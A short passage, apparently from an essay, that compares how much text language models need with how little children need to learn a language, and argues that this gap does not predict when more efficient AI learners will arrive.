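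The comparison with children isn't quite fair to the models, because a large model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, while a 12-year-old knows far less. A child also has experience beyond words and a brain shaped by evolution, and we don't know how much each contributes to the difference.

Children learn a language from under 100 million words and ordinary experience, so better learning must be possible. This doesn't tell us how to build such a learner or how long it will take. Closing a 100,000-fold gap in data efficiency would take about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year, but there is no good evidence for that rate. A single discovery could also close much of the gap at once. Children learned just as efficiently in 1958, when Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, but nobody could have used that fact to predict when AlexNet would appear.
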